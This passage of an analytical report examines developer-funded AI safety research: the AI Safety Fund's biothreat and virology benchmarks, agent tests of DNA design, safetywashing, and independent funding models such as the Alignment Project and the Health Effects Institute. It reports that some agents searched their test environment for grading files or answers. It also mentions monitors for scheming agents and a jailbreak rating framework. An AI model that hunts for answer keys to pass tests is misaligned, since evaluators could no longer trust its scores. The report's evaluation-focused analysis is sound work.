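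Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without an AI model. It was also small, took place entirely on paper, and came from a company deciding whether to release one of the two models. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. When the risk is catastrophic, one unusually successful person may matter more than the median. Still, the trial is a good reason not to treat a high score on the virology test as proof that a beginner could do the work.

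A better way to find out is to put beginners in a laboratory, as the Frontier Model Forum does in a separate study with Sentinel Bio. One group gets a leading AI model, and the other gets only the internet. Both groups attempt the same multi-step procedure, which requires a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four.

### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Nemesys Insights and its partner, Frontier Design Group, objected that most existing benchmarks were long lists of questions with few links between them, so the total score could hide what mattered. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models and 100 questions. One model answers 40 correctly and the other 50, so the second looks more dangerous. Sorting the questions into ten groups of ten, each for a different aspect of risk, might show that the first model answered four correctly in every group, while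 the second answered all of them in five groups and none in the rest. Which model is more dangerous then depends on which five groups the second one answered.

They also complained that earlier benchmarks concentrated on sophisticated attackers, although people with little skill are more likely to try an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. They added that the benchmarks tested mainly biology, although much of an attacker's work would be practical planning.

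Their answer was to break the process down into five levels: categories, elements, tasks, queries and prompts. A harmless example is selling bread at a market. "Production" would be a category, making the dough an element of it, keeping the yeast alive a task, and "How often should I feed a sourdough starter?" a query. A prompt is the exact wording a tester types into the model, and one query can lead to several prompts. The tester can then add up the results at any level and see, for example, that a model helps a lot with making dough but hardly at all with finding customers.

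The team built the benchmark in stages:

1. Ten biosecurity experts reviewed and expanded a draft outline, which ended up with nine categories and 27 elements.
2. The same experts identified 117 tasks. They marked each one as essential or merely helpful, as technical, operational or both, and by how much they thought an AI model could contribute.
3. Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote 2,991 queries. The non-experts, mostly graduate students or people of similar background, were there to ask the sort of question that an attacker without training might ask.
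4. Researchers cut these to 1,361. They removed queries that were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside those about terrorism in general.
5. The team collected over 7,000 candidate prompts and reduced them to 1,010.

At least three people, including at least one expert, wrote queries for each task, and the number rose to five where the experts thought AI could help extensively. This method is more systematic than asking specialists to write whatever questions occur to them, but it still depends on them to think of the right tasks.

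*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of candidate prompts: people writing prompts online, red-teaming, and existing benchmarks. For the red-teaming, the team planned detailed scenarios for participants with different levels of skill, so that the prompts would resemble what real attackers might ask.

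The most important filter was for what the team calls "uplift diagnosticity", which means that a good answer to the prompt would show that the model offers more than ordinary search tools do. Ackerman and colleagues accept that gathering public information much faster than a person could is also a form of uplift, and a benchmark without easily searchable questions may well miss some of it. About one in seven candidate prompts remained after this filter, deduplication and a quality check.

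The team then tried the benchmark on a single frontier model. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes how they ran the prompts, had people evaluate the answers and analysed the risk along several dimensions. They concluded that the benchmark, which they had built themselves, was a viable way to assess a model's biosecurity risk quickly, find the main sources of that risk and decide which to reduce first. A pilot on one model can show that the procedure works, but not whether the benchmark would distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one.

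Human grading makes the benchmark more expensive to use than the virology test, which a computer can mark. When Nemesys separately evaluated Amazon's Nova Premier model on 120 other prompts, three experts scored every answer, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). With three experts per answer, a full run of the 1,010 prompts would need more than 3,000 scores. A developer could afford that for a major release, but probably not for every version it trains.

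The three papers came out in December 2025, about six months after the Forum said they were waiting for an information hazard review. Ackerman and colleagues name all nine categories in the public version but withhold the details of the last four. They restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. People with an established record in AI safety can ask for the full outline. Wider release of the complete set of tasks and queries was to depend on a further formal assessment.

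These restrictions are sensible, but they mean most readers can check only the method, not the questions. The virology test is somewhat more open. The Frontier Model Forum says the test's dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that at least one AI developer lists it among its tests.

Nemesys's benchmark covers only bacteria. It leaves out models connected to automated laboratories or specialised biological design programs, and it barely addresses agents. More fundamentally, nobody on the team, to its knowledge, had ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the team had to reason from past cases. A determined attacker might think of something it had missed. Ackerman and colleagues therefore recommend using benchmarks together with red-teaming and other methods.

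### The second round

The 11 projects in the second round cover a wider range of topics. The Frontier Model Forum has announced each project's title and recipient but has not described the work, so the classification below is based on the titles and may misplace one or two.

| Kind | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | FutureHouse | AI-driven experimental design |
| Agent evaluation | SecureBio | Tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
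| Agent evaluation | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer |
| Benchmark and uplift study | Nemesys Insights | "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| Uplift study | Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| Automated red-teaming | Faculty AI | Biosecurity risks |
| Adversarial testing | FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
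| Monitoring of agents | Apollo Research | Black-box monitors for scheming |
| Multi-agent oversight | Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised oversight of networks of agents |
| Multi-agent research | University of Toronto | Sanctions in groups of agents |
| Detection | California Institute of Technology | "Protein mimetic" biological threats |

The first seven projects in the table all test models in some way, which was the Fund's original purpose. The other four are closer to building or studying defences. Apollo Research's monitor, for instance, is meant to catch an agent that pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It is "black-box" because it relies on the agent's visible behaviour, without access to the model's internal workings. The University of Toronto's project studies how agents in a group penalise one another, which doesn't happen when a tester questions one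 model at a time.

Both uplift studies seem to be about cybersecurity. If "ICS" stands for industrial control systems, Nemesys is studying the computers that run power stations, factories and water supplies. Judging by its title, Morgan State's study compares people's performance with and without AI tools, so it could produce the kind of evidence that neither of the two earlier benchmarks provides.

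Under the Fund's one-year limit, several of these projects could still be running in autumn 2026, so it's too early to fault them for not having published results.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), SecureBio's benchmark for agents in biology, is the published result most likely to have come from the grants so far. It appeared about seven months after the award, and its subject closely matches the title of SecureBio's grant. This evidence is circumstantial, and SecureBio may have paid for the work from another source.

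The benchmark tests models as agents, with tools such as web search, because people now rarely use a leading model to produce text alone. It follows a principle similar to Nemesys's, that each task should correspond to one step on a path towards harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole path. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the tasks include writing code to run a liquid-handling robot, which measures and mixes samples automatically. Another tests how well a safeguard holds up, which FAR.AI's project also seems to study.

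The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for a task in DNA design, a routine part of molecular biology. An agent receives a long DNA sequence and must plan how to divide it into shorter pieces that a laboratory could order and join. It works in an isolated computing environment, with a limit of 800 messages and two and a half hours. A program then runs four checks on the plan, and the agent fails if the plan fails any of them. Reflection gave each of its 13 models ten sequences, with three attempts at each.

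Three models, GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed every attempt they completed. Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed attempts (82.1%) but ranked only eleventh. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once. Open-weight models are therefore already close to the maximum score on this task, only months after SecureBio published the benchmark. Ten sequences are too few to say much about DNA design in general, and passing the checks doesn't prove that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would join in a laboratory.

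Reflection also read the agents' working notes and found that several had speculated about how it would grade them. Beam and Inkling 1T also searched their computing environment for files that might contain the grading program or the expected answers. They found nothing that helped, and GLM-5.2 got its perfect score without looking. Unlike a model that only answers written questions, an agent with a computer can search for the answers, so anyone who builds a test for agents has to keep the answers out of their reach.

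## The cases for and against safety research paid for by developers

Hardly anyone seems to have criticised the AI Safety Fund by name. Its supporters have explained it in announcements and reports, but the case against it comes from people who were mostly discussing other subjects. Journalists and academics commented on the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, three months before the Fund existed. Researchers studied the weaknesses of safety benchmarks in 2024, and in 2026 people argued about whether AI companies can regulate themselves. Some of their points apply directly to the Fund, and others only in part.

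### The case for the Fund

Supporters argue that developers should help decide which safety research gets funded. A useful test depends on knowing what the newest models can almost do and how people already misuse them, and developers learn both first.

The case for developer-funded safety research has some merit. When the Forum began to publish advice on testing in 2024, its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* reported "little scientific consensus" to draw on. The Forum relied on interviews and workshops with its members' own experts. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, said in Confino's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that regulators "will always be behind" because they see the technology from outside, while companies have detailed knowledge and money for research. He wasn't defending the Forum, and he said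 policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence.

Critics can reply that a company can share what it knows without paying for the research or helping to choose it. The companies themselves also lack much of the missing knowledge. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may lack the expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects.

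Another argument for the Fund is that pooling should leave researchers freer than a single company's grant would. A researcher who depends on one company's grant has a reason not to annoy that company. Four companies and four philanthropic donors back the Fund, so a result that embarrasses one company annoys only one of its eight backers. The counterargument is that the companies also share interests. They may disagree about a finding that OpenAI's model is riskier than Google's, but none of them gains from a finding that all frontier models need stricter rules. Pooling gives little protection to a researcher who reaches the second conclusion. The Fund also hasn't published how much each backer gave, so one may have given far more than the others.

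The companies also argued that some research will happen in time only if companies pay for it, because models change within months and governments take years to pass laws and set up agencies, while companies can pay for research now. The Fund's record is poor support for this, since it made its second-round awards more than two years after its launch. At least one government, the UK's, also moved quickly. It had appointed a chair for its taskforce on advanced AI models by July 2023, according to ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*.

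A better version of the argument is that governments lack the resources to test models well. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that directs charitable giving by entrepreneurs, reported in 2026 that regulators were allowed to test frontier models but still lacked the resources to look for the right dangers or to compare results. The American, British and EU bodies responsible for testing need outside expertise to do their basic work, and somebody has to pay to develop it. That needn't be the developers: Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen regulators' capacity and to make the institutions that use evaluations more durable.

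Supporters have better evidence that the Fund helps to build a field. Outside testing, whether voluntary or compulsory, needs competent testers. There are few of them, and grants let more groups learn the work, so the Fund can do good even if its backers have mixed motives. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its report on third-party assessments that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, and that people who combine deep subject knowledge with skill at drawing out a model's abilities "remain scarce". The Fund's second round alone supported four universities as well as specialist AI safety groups.

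The objection to developers' funding is that as the field grows on it, the field may come to depend on it. Apollo Research shows how this could happen. In its report, the Forum names Apollo as a group with special methods for detecting scheming in developers' models, and the Fund paid Apollo to build monitors for scheming. Such a group may have to judge the companies that help to fund it, and a grant of at most one year doesn't give it a secure income. The Forum seems aware of the wider problem, since it calls for "sustainable funding models" for assessors in the same report.

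### The methods developers have shared

If testers use different terms and procedures, nobody can compare their results. Developers have already tried many of these procedures, so guidance they write together should make other people's tests more useful. The guidance comes from the Forum rather than the Fund, but the Fund needs something like it to achieve its aim of standardised evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, sorts tests done before a model's release by method (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials with people) and by objective.

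| Objective | What the testers want to know | Usual timing and method |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability evaluation | The most harmful thing the model could do | After the developer has trained the model to follow instructions, but before it adds safeguards; testers may train the model further or give it tools |
| Safeguard evaluation | How much of that ability users can still reach | After the developer adds safeguards, and again after changes; testers mainly vary the prompts |
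| Uplift study | How much the model helps people do a task | A controlled trial, with a comparison group that uses other resources |

One of the top two rows covers tests of what a model can do, and the other covers attempts to break its safeguards. If a company reports only on the safeguards, the public doesn't know what could happen if someone broke them.

The Forum published a similar classification for biology on the same day, with help from outside experts as well as its members. It followed with longer reports in 2025. One of these, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, warns that evaluations differ greatly in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. It also recommends threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm and how before choosing a test.

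The report on third-party assessments goes furthest towards describing a role for outsiders. In it, the Frontier Model Forum gives them three possible jobs:

- **Confirmation.** They check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, by examining whether a test measures what it claims to, or by judging whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion.
- **Robustness.** They apply their own methods, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.
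- **Supplementation.** They contribute specialist knowledge or extra staff to the developer's internal tests.

The Forum is fairly frank about the limits of each method. To repeat a test, an assessor may need an almost identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. An assessor who only reviews documents can miss weaknesses that an attack would reveal. The most dangerous attack may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying to break the model.

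Critics will notice that the same report leaves much of the control with developers, who decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". It even allows a company's own staff to be involved in some open-ended assessments, provided they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests, which stretches the meaning of "third-party" considerably. The Forum answers that the science is still young, so its report describes current practice and does not prescribe standards. Early standards could lock in bad tests, but a company that follows guidance of this kind can still choose an easy assessment.

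The Forum's newest shared method is more specific and rates jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains how to rate them by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of task they work for, and how easy they are to use and to discover. A common rating would help companies fix the worst jailbreaks first. Officers of five of the six member companies, all but Meta, praised the framework in the announcement. The Forum has not yet tested whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

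In 2023, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro that the chances of "a group of diehard competitors" agreeing on a useful common solution and getting it adopted everywhere were "practically zero". The competitors have since agreed on definitions and some methods, so the prediction was partly wrong. But it also covered worldwide adoption for both open and closed models, and the Forum is nowhere near that.

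### The case against the Fund

The oldest complaint is that the companies being tested help choose the questions. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, welcomed the Forum "in principle" in the same ITPro article, but said that its announcement focused on technical approaches and that responsible AI raised much wider social questions. She also stressed the need to avoid conflicts of interest in critical research on AI's effects.

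Her remarks suggest an argument against the Fund. Funders influence which questions researchers ask, and companies have reason to prefer questions whose answers they can accept. Developer-funded research may therefore neglect important subjects even if every study is honest. The Fund's published themes and project titles partly fit this concern, since they cover weapons, cyber attacks, deception and AI agents, but not jobs, privacy or the developers' market power.

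Supporters can reply that a fund of about $10 million has to be narrow, and that it chose some of the most serious harms. These subjects are also uncomfortable for the companies. The Fund helped pay for a test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, which is not a reassuring result. A cynic might answer that even an alarming result advertises how capable the model is. There is plenty of evidence from other industries on whether funders' money changes research in practice.

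The companies can also stop paying. A group that hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid upsetting its funders, even if nobody threatens it, and grants that last a year at most make the next application a constant concern. The Fund has announced no new call since its second round, which has probably added to the worry. All grants end, including public ones, as supporters may point out, and Founders Pledge warns that governments can dismantle the institutions meant to use evaluations. But a foundation or government department is seldom the subject of the research it funds.

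A further argument would apply even if the money came from somewhere else:

1. An outside researcher can't test a closed model without access that its developer controls.
2. For some tests, the best version of the model is the one without safeguards, which the developer normally keeps private.
3. The developer decides who may use that version, when and for how long.

Therefore a developer can limit what researchers discover without having any say over their grants.

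The Forum's own classification supports the second premise, since it places maximal capability evaluations before developers add safeguards. But the Fund's first round paid only for research on "deployed versions" of models. Grantees could study what ordinary users can get a model to do, but for closed models they couldn't use the Fund's money to study the version without safeguards, which the Forum considers best for finding the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

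The companies can reasonably reply that a model without safeguards could help someone cause the harm that the research is supposed to prevent, so they can't hand it to everyone who asks. The Frontier Model Forum also says that a representative version may be enough for some open-ended tests. The risk of misuse justifies checking a researcher's security arrangements, but it doesn't show that the developer should decide who passes.

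A company can also gain a reputation for safety by funding research, without making its models safer. Companies want customers and lawmakers to trust them, a research fund costs little compared with building frontier models, and outsiders find it hard to tell a serious programme from a token one.

Much of the press criticism in 2023 made this argument. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, Dupré wrote of the Forum, "Because self-regulation always goes so well!" PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’* reported the more specific complaint that many of the practices promised in the companies' White House commitments already existed. This complaint is relevant to the Fund because the Forum presented the Fund as a way of keeping one of those commitments.

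One contributor to an online discussion was less sure. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the contributor wrote that some industry groups are "a cheap way to get good PR" while others are powerful and independent. To judge which kind the Forum was, the contributor wanted to know its budget, how many full-time staff it had and to whom they answered. The Forum has since disclosed revenue of about $3 million for 2025 and a board made up of its members' employees. It therefore has money to operate, but it isn't independent of its members.

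Supporters can argue that a company's motive matters little, because governments and rival companies can use a good test even if the company paid for it to get good publicity. This is true of the virology test, which other developers have used. The argument is a weaker defence of the companies' own conduct, because a company can use a test without changing its model or delaying the release after a bad result.

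### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the worry about reputation measurable. The term means presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, the more capable models that developers build anyway will score better on it without any special work on safety. A company can then advertise the higher score as a safety achievement.

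To find out how many benchmarks have this problem, Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They arranged the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, to work out how much weight to give each test. With these weights written as PC₁, the general ability of model i is:

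capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is exactly reversed. They arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

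| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
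| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general ability, and the choice of scoring rule could determine whether a benchmark was. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, which researchers often use to measure calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in the language models because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks when a model is highly accurate. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. So a developer that compares its models by Brier score can report better calibration when the models have mainly become more accurate.

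Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind, one of the Fund's backers, for using part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety measure, although BBQ included that part as an ordinary question-answering comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

They blame grant applicants as well as companies, because researchers may describe work on general ability as safety work to attract money. They propose that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with general ability. The Fund's eight published criteria did not include this.

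The finding is less damaging to the Fund than it appears, because the Fund's best-known benchmarks test dangerous knowledge, as WMDP does. A more capable model usually gets a worse safety score on such benchmarks, so a company can't improve the score just by building a better model. Ren and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are generally not prone to safetywashing. Several of these researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which later published the virology test with SecureBio.

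The same figure does support a different complaint, that the test is largely redundant. A correlation of −87.5% is almost as strong as the 88.8% for QuALITY, but in the opposite direction. If a weapons-knowledge test ranks models in nearly the reverse order of their general ability, a general benchmark could have supplied most of the same information more cheaply. The best reply is that the virology test did more than rank models. SecureBio also gave questions to experts, and no general ability score could have shown that models were outscoring them.

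The study covered models available by 2024 with a very wide range of ability, which tends to produce strong correlations. The link may be weaker among today's leading models, which are closer in ability. The share of "around half" also depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. QuALITY, for example, is a reading test that some safety researchers use in their experiments.

### The dispute over self-regulation in 2026

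In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by AI companies and backed by the US government. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory for the American market.

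The case against relying on voluntary bodies is that they bind only the companies that join and stay. A reckless company has the least reason to do either, so these bodies can't be relied on where the danger is greatest. TechCentral noted that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, and that Hassabis hadn't explained how an American body would compel Chinese companies to take part. Hassabis expects prestige to attract companies, since being tested would mark them out as important.

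Some of the strongest support for government regulation comes from the Forum's own members. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Others distrust the government as well as the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, called for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control.

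The Fund sets no rules, so this dispute doesn't decide whether its grants are worthwhile. A public regulator would need good tests as much as an industry body would. Critics worry that a visible research programme makes voluntary arrangements look sufficient, and so weakens demand for anything stronger.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides could accept that outside testing is useful and that there is too little of it. They disagree about four questions of fact:

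- **Influence.** Does developers' money change what researchers study or conclude, and can an independent administrator or a pooled fund prevent this?
- **Access.** Can outside researchers test models at the stage where the risk arises, or only the versions that developers choose to give them?
- **Scale and effect.** Is there enough money, does it arrive in time, and do developers change their models or plans because of the results?
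- **Public authority.** Will developers keep voluntary commitments when doing so costs them money or lets a rival get ahead, or must a government be able to compel them?

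## Funds that take developers' money but leave the decisions to others

Some funds take developers' money without letting developers run them. The reasoning is that companies should pay, because they create the risk and can afford the research, but someone else should choose the questions and the researchers. A developer that doesn't pick the grantees may still influence the research through the wording of a call for proposals or a say over publication, and it can always refuse to fund another round.

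OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI developers have no "comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful inquiry. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 new backers brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million grant made up almost half of the increase and about a fifth of the total.

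Four of the Forum's six member companies are backers: Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, through its cloud business. The others include:

- the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes;
- two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency;
- the Canadian research organisation CIFAR;
- philanthropic and investment funds, among them Schmidt Sciences, which also supports the AI Safety Fund.

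AISI announced a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so the four companies' combined share is unclear. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million, nearly four times what the AI Safety Fund has awarded in its two rounds.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chose the projects in two stages, which it describes in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and up to 500 on what they would deliver. AISI's reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to do the work. Each shortlisted applicant then spent about four weeks improving the plan and budget with a "research sponsor" from AISI before submitting a full application.

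A panel assessed the full applications and made recommendations, and a Selection Board made the final decisions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept research sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias" (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025), since someone who has helped write a proposal will probably want it to win.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. Fewer than 8% of all applications succeeded, but more than half of those shortlisted did. The research sponsors had also reviewed the expressions of interest, so AISI's own staff made over nine-tenths of the rejections, and the independent panel saw only the remaining applications.

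OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection and only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that could receive grants. The dates support this. Applications closed in September 2025, and AISI had planned to tell applicants the results by 19 November. OpenAI's contribution became public the following February, long after the topics and criteria were fixed. A company that contributes that late has little chance to steer the research, though it can see roughly what it is funding.

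Anthropic and Amazon joined at the start, so the dates are weaker evidence in their case. Under the application guidance, each funder could also review and score applications "according to their own criteria". AISI doesn't seem to have said which funders did so, or whether a low score from one funder could get a proposal rejected or only deprive it of that funder's money. Until it does, outsiders can't be sure that the companies left the choice entirely to others.

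The project's advisory board raises similar doubts. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven members, including Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter had joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. A third member, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account, and the advisers may have had no vote on grants. AISI could settle the matter by publishing who sat on the Selection Board and who recused themselves. Still, it has named its advisers, which the AI Safety Fund never did.

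The publication rules are looser than one might expect of a government programme. AISI said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. It expected projects with venture capital, where an investor takes a share of the company, to face more restrictions for commercial reasons. Recipients own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, which in principle could include the companies that back it.

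Researchers also have to keep AISI satisfied throughout a project, because it normally pays each month for work already done, provided they have reported on their milestones. If a project can't be finished, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. These terms are common for public grants and give the companies no special power.

### Alignment research and awkward results

The Alignment Project mostly pays for a different kind of research from the AI Safety Fund. AISI asked for ways to prevent dangerous actions by AI systems, or to design systems that don't attempt them, whereas the Fund began with tests of what existing models can do. AISI highlighted three of its 60 grants:

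- LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

All three could be valuable, but none is likely to embarrass a backer. A theorem about training doesn't show that one company's model is more dangerous than its rival's. The project has therefore had little chance to show that its rules would protect a researcher who found something a funder disliked. Another AISI programme, the Challenge Fund, covers subjects closer to the AI Safety Fund's. It offers up to £200,000 for research on topics such as cyber attacks and misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, which names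 no company as a backer.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer, and in March the project still expected one, according to its website. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason there, but said it expected to offer other academic grants. Neither the Alignment Project nor the AI Safety Fund seems to have opened a new call this year.

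### The Health Effects Institute

American air pollution research has used a similar design for longer. In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The industry and its regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), were on poor terms, and they produced what *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) calls "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the EPA and the companies set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce research that both could trust. Dan Greenbaum was HEI's president when he published that description.

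HEI separates payment from choice in five steps:

1. The EPA and vehicle makers around the world provide its core funding in balanced shares.
2. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of its board.
3. The board appoints a Research Committee, without needing the sponsors' approval, and this committee chooses studies by competition.
4. The board also appoints a separate Review Committee, which examines the results.
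5. HEI publishes every result, favourable or not, together with the Review Committee's commentary.

Sponsors can influence HEI's priorities through its five-year strategic plan, but they take no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. Researchers are free to publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. HEI takes no positions on policy because its board worries that people would read later findings as a defence of its earlier recommendations.

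The system was slow to produce results. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US Congress's auditors, found that HEI had 49 projects, estimated to cost $15 million, and had completed only four. By 2022 HEI had produced nearly 400 studies, re-analyses and reviews.

### The re-analysis of the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known test concerned the Harvard Six Cities Study, which it had not originally run. The study followed 8,111 people and estimated how air pollution affected their risk of death. Mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin. The findings helped justify limits on fine particles that were costly for power stations burning fossil fuels. But the researchers had promised to keep the participants' health records confidential, so opponents couldn't check the numbers.

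According to DieselNet, a technical site on diesel engines, the EPA, Congress and industry all asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to re-examine the evidence. HEI published the results in July 2000 as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society*, which also covered a second, larger study of pollution and mortality.

According to the Health Effects Institute, a team led by Daniel Krewski first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. The team then tested whether the findings held up under other statistical models.

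The audit found a programming error. In five of the six cities, the original researchers had stopped counting some participants too early and lost about 1% of the follow-up time. Krewski's team restored 928 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year) and 14 deaths, and still reproduced almost all of the original results, including the 26% difference between Steubenville and Portage.

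Both sides had good reasons to accept the result. They had asked for the re-analysis before anyone knew how it would turn out, and both funded HEI, but neither chose which studies it supported. Krewski's team could use all the data without making private records public. The team also reported the mistake it found, which made its general support for the study more believable.

It is harder to show that everyone accepted it. The argument over confidential data continued long after 2000. Harvard Magazine (2018) described "aggressive scrutiny" of the study from Congress and the EPA on the grounds that it relied on "so-called secret science". The EPA had been among those that asked for the re-analysis, but its leadership had since changed. The power companies, which stood to lose a lot from the findings, were not among HEI's core sponsors. The re-analysis settled whether the numbers were right,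 but people could still object to the rules that followed.

HEI has since used the same structure for research on oil and gas extraction. Its offshoot, HEI Energy, also has separate committees for choosing and reviewing studies. An AI version would be possible, but it would need sponsors who disagree enough to keep each other honest.

### Writing the test together, or paying alone

Developers can also take part in the research themselves, openly. Company engineers, academics and people from civil society formed a working group to write AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons released in December 2024. MLCommons is a consortium of technology companies, universities and other organisations. The benchmark measures how a chatbot responds to hazardous requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps about half of the roughly 24,000 prompts secret so that developers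 can't train their models on them.

Having companies help write the AILuminate benchmark draws on their knowledge and makes it harder for them to dismiss the scores. But they also help decide what counts as a failure, and a group that works by agreement may drop a test that several members dislike. AILuminate produces a shared measure instead of funding separate studies, so it can't do much for a researcher whose question the group hasn't considered.

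At the other extreme, one company can fund and run a grant program by itself. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, announced grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models. The grants are credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics, such as training models to be better at defending computers than at attacking them, and invites other ideas.

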